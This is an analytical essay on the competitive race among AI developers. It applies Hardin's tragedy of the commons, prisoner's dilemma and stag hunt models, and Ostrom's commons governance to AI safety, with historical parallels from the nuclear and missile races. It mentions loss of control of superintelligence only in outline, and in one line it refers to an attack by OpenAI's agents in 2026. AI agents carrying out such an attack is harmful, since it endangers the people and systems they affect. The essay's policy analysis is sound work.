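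Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead to do what it thought right, and that it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. His best evidence may be that Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

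## Whether technological competition is a tragedy of the commons

Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. Anthropic was then much like a herdsman who keeps a cow off the common and watches a neighbour add one. Hardin's story fits that episode well but other parts of the history badly, and the remedy depends on which situation developers are in. If they have the herdsmen's incentives, somebody has to fine them or own the shared resource. If they would all gladly hold back provided the others did, they may only need a reliable way to check on one another.

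### What developers use up

Safety from extinction is a public good, as Bostrom argued, and not strictly a commons. Like an open pasture, it is available to people who contribute nothing to it, but unlike the pasture, it isn't used up when people benefit from it.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American research group that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011, has tried to bring older social science on collective action problems into the debate about AI. In their literature review *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) complained that most writers on the subject had largely ignored this research. They distinguished cases where private and common interests diverge, as in a dangerous race, from cases where they mostly agree, as when companies need a shared technical platform. They also asked whether the result depends on one actor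 or on many.

Suppose each of ten teams has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a safety method that everyone can use. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. Suppose also that a single careless team can cause a disaster, and that each team has a 95 per cent chance of being careful. The chance that all ten are careful is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. An eleventh team would raise the chance of the discovery to 69 per cent, but it would also raise the chance of disaster from 40 to 43 per cent. A donor should back the best teams to promote the discovery, but worry about the least careful ones to prevent a disaster.

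Markets can supply some kinds of safety. De Neufville (2021), summarising the review, notes that private and common interests are usually easy to reconcile when a seller can exclude people who don't pay and the supply doesn't run out. A company can charge for a chatbot that reliably follows instructions, so it has a reason to make one. But it can't limit protection from extinction to people who pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) points out a drawback to sharing safety work freely, which is that some safety measures also make AI more capable. Much the same worry led MIRI to keep its research private.

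Hardin's comparison works best if the shared resource is the amount of risk that the world will tolerate. Suppose people would accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year from all AI projects together. A developer that creates a risk of 0.5 per cent leaves half of that for everyone else, much as one country's emissions use up part of a carbon budget. But no government has set such a limit, and nobody can measure how much of it each project uses, whereas herdsmen can see the grass getting shorter.

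### The same race as two different games

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, worked out when a race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a matter of trust. In their model, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and hurrying by neglecting safety. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one hurries, the careful one has a chance *x* of being first, which is above zero but less than a half. If either hurries, both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

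Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a careful country has a one in four chance against a rival that hurries. If *c* is 1, a country can expect these results:

| *c* = 1 | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Takes care | 6 | 3 |
| Hurries | 7 | 5 |

Each country does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both end at 5 when they could have had 6. This is Hardin's pasture with two herdsmen. If the danger is greater and *c* is 4, the results change:

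| *c* = 4 | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Takes care | 6 | 0 |
| Hurries | 4 | 2 |

A country now does better by taking care if its rival also takes care, but still does better by hurrying if its rival hurries. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will leave to chase a hare. In this model the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which here is 0.25 × 8, or 2.

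When *c* is 1, inspections alone achieve nothing, because a country that knows its rival is careful can gain 1 by hurrying. Only a fine of more than 2 would make care the better choice whatever the rival does. When *c* is 4, a country will take care without any fine if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections could give it that confidence. A fine of 1 would also help, by lowering the confidence a country needs from 50 per cent to 25 per cent.

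Abraham and colleagues make the important assumption that both countries judge the danger alike. If one country thinks *c* is 4 and its rival thinks it is 1, the rival will hurry whatever happens. The worried country, expecting this, will hurry too. Convincing only one government of the danger therefore doesn't stop the race.

They also studied a longer race, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Even when *c* is 1, two countries that each pick a pace and stick to it can both choose care if it earns them more each round than hurrying would. The difference need be only 0.11 if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, but it must be 1 if the chance is 50 per cent. An agreement is therefore easiest to keep while AGI still seems far away, but governments are least likely to think they need one then.

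### Commons that their users govern well

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, objected that Hardin had described a pasture without rules, whose users apparently never spoke to one another. Many real commons have members, meetings and penalties. In one set of case studies, 33 of 44 groups of coastal fishers had worked out their own informal rules about who could fish where. In Nepal, farmer-run irrigation systems generally delivered water more fairly and produced more rice than government-run ones.

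Ostrom and her colleagues also tested the idea in the laboratory. Eight people could each invest tokens in a shared resource that paid less as they overused it. The group did best if it invested 36 tokens in total, while standard game theory predicted that selfish players would invest 64. People who could not communicate invested even more. But groups that talked face to face and chose to set up their own system of fines earned about 90 per cent of the best possible return.

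No particular rule worked everywhere, so Ostrom looked for broader features that long-lived systems shared and failed ones lacked. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists the eight conditions she arrived at. AI developers at the end of 2026 meet some of them much better than others:

| Ostrom's condition | Among AI developers |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Few companies can train the most powerful models, but nobody can keep a new one out |
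| Rules that suit local conditions | Companies write safety policies to suit their own models |
| Users can help to change the rules | Companies can, but the public shares the risk and has little say |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators |
| Penalties that match the offence | Companies have no agreed penalties for one another |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Companies mostly have lawsuits, which are neither |
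| Outside authorities respect the users' right to make rules | Antitrust law may forbid companies to agree on a slowdown |
| Larger systems have several layers of rules | Company policies and national laws exist, but no world body can bind both the United States and China |

The biggest gaps are in monitoring and penalties, which Ostrom found in every case where users had organised themselves. Penalties usually started low and grew if someone kept breaking the rules. She found no group that used the arrangement Dasdan analysed, in which a single violation ends everybody's restraint. The AI companies' promises come close to that arrangement, since they now depend on what rivals do. Companies could instead first deny a careless member access to shared security warnings, then exclude it from joint research if it offended again.

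Weakly enforced official rules may restrain people less than conversation does. In a field experiment in rural Colombia, villagers decided how much to take from an imaginary forest. Those who faced an official limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection and a fine, took more than those who had talked to one another first. But the villagers who talked were all making decisions about the same forest, whereas most of the people an AI company could harm never meet its managers.

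Ostrom didn't expect her findings to transfer easily to the whole planet. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues placed large resources that depend on international cooperation among the hardest to manage, and in *Challenge of Common Pool Resources*, Ostrom (2008) repeated that governance had proved more difficult globally than locally. The people who run the leading AI companies resemble a fishing village in that they are few and many have worked together, but the damage they could cause is global. Fishers can also watch their catch fall and change the rules next season, whereas AI developers would have to learn from smaller accidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026.

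*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies Ostrom's conditions to shared data, model weights and computing power. These are more promising subjects, because a cooperative or foundation can own them and decide who may use them. But even a well-run shared dataset might not slow a race between companies that have their own data.

Ostrom also thought that officials had made matters worse by recommending one ideal solution for every commons. De Neufville and Baum reach a similar view about AI. They consider government regulation, private markets and self-organisation, and recommend a mixture because none is likely to solve every problem. That advice is sensible but doesn't say what to do first. Ostrom's cases suggest starting with monitoring, because rule-breakers have to be identified before anyone can penalise them.

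### Whether talk of a race can start one

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the possible effects of such language. They accepted that it partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers, but thought it carried dangers of its own, in addition to those of an actual race. Developers might neglect safety and governance, and the risk of conflict might rise. They looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

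The stag hunt shows how this could happen. When *c* is 4, a country that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to take care expects a payoff of 3.6 from taking care and 3.2 from hurrying, so it takes care. If alarming speeches lower its estimate to 40 per cent, it expects 2.4 from care and 2.8 from hurrying, so it hurries. Its rival then has reason to hurry too. In the prisoner's dilemma the speeches would make no difference, because both countries would already be hurrying. People who worry about race rhetoric are therefore assuming, knowingly or not, that whether a country hurries depends on how much it trusts its rival to take care.

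This is awkward for organisations that campaign against races, because they have to tell people that a race is happening. Tegmark's phrase "suicide race" is one attempt to avoid the problem, since it implies that nobody can win. Others criticise the comparison with an arms race directly. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) said that the comparison misrepresents the risks and creates new ones, and the Bennett School's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) includes contributions that still dispute it.

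Sometimes a country races against a rival that is not racing. *Are you really in a race?* (2022), by Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, describes two such cases. The first concerns Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939, fearing that Germany would build a bomb, he and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American effort. Germany considered a crash programme but decided against it in June 1942, partly because its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The Manhattan Project carried on, and in its most expensive year cost 0.4 per cent of American national income. Belfield thinks it may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade.

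Roosevelt approved the American atomic bomb programme in October 1941, eight months before Germany gave up trying to build a bomb, so nobody could have known during that time that Germany would stop. The mistake was to keep racing afterwards. Joseph Rotblat heard in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, and he was the only scientist to resign over it.

Belfield's other story is about the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, worked 70-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack. He and a colleague didn't join RAND's generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect. In 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, while the United States had about forty. Belfield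 thinks the false alarm may have brought the missile build-up forward by about five years. He had heard people who worked on AI risk talk about their pensions in the same way.

Belfield wants AI researchers to demand good evidence that a rival is racing before they support a crash programme, and to be wary of secrecy. Officials classified the 1961 estimate above top secret, which helped the myth persist. He also reminds scientists that governments can't run such a programme without them, so they can refuse to join or can leave.

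Some readers of the essay objected that this was hindsight. If Hitler had been building a bomb, the scientists who waited for proof would have made a terrible mistake. Others objected to the choice of cases, since American officials had also expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build a bomb, and it took four years. Belfield accepted that his examples don't show which error is more common, and had already written that Szilard and his colleagues were arguably right to start. In the stag hunt table, either error lowers a country's payoff by 2. A country that wrongly suspects a careful rival gets 4 instead of 6, and one that wrongly trusts a hurrying rival gets 0 instead of 2. Neither suspicion nor trust is a safe default, so it is valuable to find out whether a rival is hurrying.

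Belfield's warning applies better to governments than to companies. AI companies announce their new models, so OpenAI can tell that Google is competing without spying on it. Belfield feared a national programme costing about $84 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project at its peak. Abraham and colleagues cite a forecast of $200 billion a year in private investment in AI. Companies could therefore outspend the programme he feared without any government deciding to race.

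### A developer would suffer too

Yudkowsky believed that a careless developer's AI would kill its makers too. If so, the developer's interests may not be so different from everybody else's. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this case by working out when a developer would want to race against a rival that has already stopped. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm of a catastrophe and *q* the chance that the winner loses control. Racing is in the developer's interest only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, which means that *q* must be below *W*/(*W* + *D*).

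The limit is 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The race is a stag hunt above the limit and a prisoner's dilemma below it. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the limit, because a rival that has stopped can't win. But a country that dreads losing will want to be much surer that its rival has stopped.

The leading companies' own estimates may put the risk above the limit. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put it at 10 per cent or more. However, a reader pointed out that the people in charge may also hope that AI will save them from ageing. A leader who thinks the benefit of winning equals the harm of a catastrophe would race at any risk below 50 per cent.

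Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allowed one country to be ahead of the other. They assumed that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. Depending on how bad the catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is and how much the winner gains, they found four possible situations:

- **Harmony:** Both countries pause, because racing offers too little to justify the danger.
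- **Trust:** Each pauses if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** The leader pauses, but the country behind sees a chance to overtake and races.
- **Preemption:** Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.

Preemption is most likely when the two countries are nearly level. Subversion calls for a different remedy from the situations in either payoff table, because the leader needs no persuading and any penalty has to fall on the country behind. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so they deserve credit for describing situations in which a pause would fail.

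The best reply to the whole argument is that a developer's own loss is only a tiny part of the total. Suppose the head of a company thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad for him as winning would be good. He will accept any risk of catastrophe below 10 per cent in order to win. If the catastrophe would be 999 times as bad for humanity as his victory would be good, humanity would want him to stop at 0.1 per cent. Between those two figures, he would gamble with other people's lives even if he had no rivals. This is the ordinary problem of a factory that pollutes a river its owner also drinks from, not a tragedy of the commons or a race of any kind, and it calls for a regulator even if every competitor disappears.

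A government may also think the danger will arrive whatever it does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) imagine that the United States believes it has a 10 per cent risk of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it stops, it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it expects to lead to either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build, even though it fears extinction.

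Katzke and Futerman reply that both countries would still prefer that neither built superintelligence, so the solution is to establish trust. They add that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, is self-defeating because a rival that saw it coming might attack first. Strict secrecy might prevent the rival from stealing the technology, but would give it more reason to attack. If the secrecy failed, the rival would keep up and racing would have brought no advantage.

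Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the opposite view in 2024. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argued that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable near superintelligence, because a country that broke it could win permanently within months. His objection is strongest if inspectors are slow. Even a country that would honour a treaty if it were sure its rival would too has reason to cheat if it might discover the rival's secret project only after losing.

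### How companies and governments have behaved

Competition seems to have reduced safety work at some companies. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test new models from several months to a few days, and linked this to competitive pressure. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which may be partly true. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to stop training is clearer evidence, because the company gave its rivals' conduct as a reason. Abraham and colleagues also mention that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, told its AI staff to work 60 hours a week to win the race to AGI. This shows how seriously he took the race, though long hours don't necessarily mean less care.

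Anthropic's six-week delay that autumn is evidence against the comparison with a commons. The company began the delay without waiting for its rivals, which a herdsman in Hardin's story would never do. But the delay was short, and a company can make a small sacrifice for its principles or reputation while refusing a large one.

Governments have mostly behaved as the race framing predicts. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 stressed American leadership, and successive administrations have restricted exports of advanced technology to China. Export controls don't fit the tragedy of the commons, however, because its herdsmen add their own cows to the pasture but don't harm their neighbours'. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between America and China and allows each to sabotage the other. In a single round of the model, both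 countries choose sabotage, although they would grow fastest if they cooperated.

None of this shows which game the governments are playing, because frightened countries also race in a stag hunt. To tell the difference, one would have to see what a country does when it learns that its rival has held back. The United States learned in 1961 that there was no missile gap but kept building missiles. Belfield suggests that such programmes are hard to stop once armies, factories and politicians depend on them. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet leaders never learned that their rival had really held back. They assumed that the Americans would cheat, and no inspectors could tell them otherwise. Belfield thinks this assumption was part of the reason for the Soviet Union's own secret programme.
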